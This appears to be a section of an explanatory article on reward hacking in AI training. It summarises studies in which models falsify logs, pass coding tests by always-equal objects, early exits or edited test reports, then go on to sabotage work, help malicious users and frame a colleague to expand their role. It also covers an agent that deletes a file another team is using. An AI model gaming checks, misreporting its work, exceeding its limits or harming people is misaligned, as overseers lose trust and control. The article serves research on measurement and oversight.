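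It is hard to know whether such training has worked. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI researchers studied reasoning about how a task is graded or supervised. In one test, which pushed the model towards falsifying a log, an early version of o3 misbehaved in 95.2 per cent of runs and the released version in 0.7 per cent. Reasoning about grading or supervision also fell, from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. The researchers couldn't yet tell whether the released model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned not to write such reasoning down.

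### Why gaming on one task matters elsewhere

Tolerating gaming on a training task is risky even if the task has no other use, because the system may learn something broader than the exploit. In an early study, Anthropic gave language models increasingly serious opportunities to cheat, to find out whether small-scale gaming could lead a model to alter its own reward. Wong and colleagues cite this study as evidence that models can move from simple hacks to complex ones.

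*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, Anthropic, November 2025) looked for wider effects of reward hacking. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) describe its design in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, which reports their own attempt to reproduce it. The Anthropic researchers taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, either in its prompt or by training it on invented documents. They then trained it on real Anthropic programming tasks that it could cheat on by creating an object that counts as equal to anything, ending the program before the tests ran, or changing the test report to a pass.

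After the model had learned to cheat, the researchers gave it six tests unrelated to the training tasks. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's summary, it misbehaved strongly and consistently on all of them, for example by sabotaging work and cooperating with malicious people. Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour much more widely.

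Three remedies worked: preventing the gaming, making safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that the shortcut was permitted. There is a plausible explanation for why the last, called *inoculation prompting*, works. A model that cheats against its developers' wishes may generalise from cheating to behaving badly in other ways, but if the prompt allows the shortcut, using it no longer counts as bad behaviour.

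Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect and the remedy in another model, Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so it could pass only by cheating. They combined several measures of misbehaviour into one score, where higher is worse. Models that had learned to cheat without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models that cheated with permission did about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. One of the permission prompts included the words "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case".

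Jose and Stastny also tried giving permission in advance by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. The model then spoke more favourably of reward hacking, but once it had learned to cheat it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than models trained without the documents. The model's stated opinion of gaming was therefore a poor guide to how training would affect it.

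Other studies have found a weaker effect or none. Golechha and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute trained four models that mostly learned to cheat but misbehaved inconsistently in other ways. In one scenario, a trading assistant could expand its own role by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules. The worst-affected model did this in 71 per cent of runs, but when the scenario was about a plan to monitor it, it misbehaved in only 3 per cent. Giving models permission to cheat had no clear benefit in these experiments.

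Yudelson and Ivanov, who had not taught their models about the exploits beforehand, found almost no wider misbehaviour, even though the models readily cheated on some unfamiliar tasks. They suggest that documents about reward hacking may lead a model to connect cheating with a malicious character, though they also considered several other explanations. The OpenAI researchers saw no misbehaviour on two of Anthropic's tests, but successful gaming was rare in the training they studied, so their result is weak evidence about models that game often.

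The effect hasn't gone away, however. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a news report, mentions an August 2026 Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously. It seems safest to treat wider misbehaviour as a risk whose causes are unclear. A developer who finds gaming in training should test the system on other tasks, especially ones where it can take actions and not just answer questions.

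Permission to cheat is best kept as a backup because, although it may limit the spread of misbehavior, it leaves the score gamed. In Golechha and colleagues' experiments, the models learned to cheat fastest when the prompt encouraged it. Common interventions can also hide emergent misalignment behind "contextual triggers", as the title of *Conditional misalignment* (2026) puts it, so a model that does well on ordinary tests may still misbehave in the circumstances that trigger it.

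### How widely current models differ

Developers don't have to accept a high rate of gaming. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker reports how often 20 models cheat on ordinary agent tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios use 11 environments, and each version of a scenario runs five times. The rates below come from Faisal, InternetUA and the tracker's own page.

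| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The rates for Google's models alone differ nearly eightfold, so a developer's name is a poor guide to how a particular model will behave. The tracker doesn't show which training methods caused the differences. It also counts some behaviour that isn't gaming in the narrow sense. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

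A low rate on these scenarios doesn't show that a model rarely games other tasks. An average of 0.8 per cent could mean that it cheats in 20 per cent of runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. The scenarios may also miss the situations where it cheats. If a model always cheats in 5 per cent of the situations it meets, a random selection of 25 has a 28 per cent chance of including none of them, and repeating each one five times doesn't lower that chance.

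The choice of scenarios can change the comparison. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 have the same rate here, but on peralice's HoneyBench, Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often as Fable 5.2. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which helps keep them out of training data but doesn't stop a model recognising that it is in a test. Reviewers can miss cheating, so UK AISI presents its rates as lower bounds.

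### Which remedy to use first

The best first step depends on whether the measurer can change the test and whether the system is still learning from it.

| Situation | What to do first |
|---|---|
| The measurer can close the weak point | Close it, search for new exploits and run the test again |
| The system can alter its own grading | Move the grading out of its reach |
| The measurer is testing a finished system and can't close the weak point in time | Forbid the shortcut, read the transcripts and report the solve rate beside the pass rate |
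| The system is still training and the weak point can't be closed | Include tasks it can do honestly, keep gamed runs out of the training data, check random runs thoroughly and stop when a separate probe test gets worse |
| Training has already reinforced the gaming | Go back to a version from before it began, repair the task and test for misbehaviour elsewhere |

Penalties can support any of these repairs, but they are a poor substitute for fixing the weak point in the measure, because their effect depends on how often gaming is detected, and training can make detection less frequent. If gaming keeps rising on a probe that the penalty doesn't affect, a larger penalty may only make the gaming harder to detect.

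The measurer should discard existing scores if nobody can separate the gamed runs from the honest ones and a good score has become weak evidence of skill. By round 4 of the original breeding programme, for example, nearly every mouse passes but few can navigate, so a pass is no longer useful evidence of navigation. Repairing the maze doesn't make the old times valid, so new evidence has to come from runs in the repaired maze.

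The measurer should drop the measure if each repair exposes another exploit with the same cause and the design can't be changed, or if the score leaves out something the measurer can't do without. Even then, the measure may have a smaller use. Before any breeding began, nine in ten passes came from navigators, so the stopwatch could still be a fair guide for mice that nobody has bred or trained for speed, as long as the researcher doesn't start using it to choose parents again.
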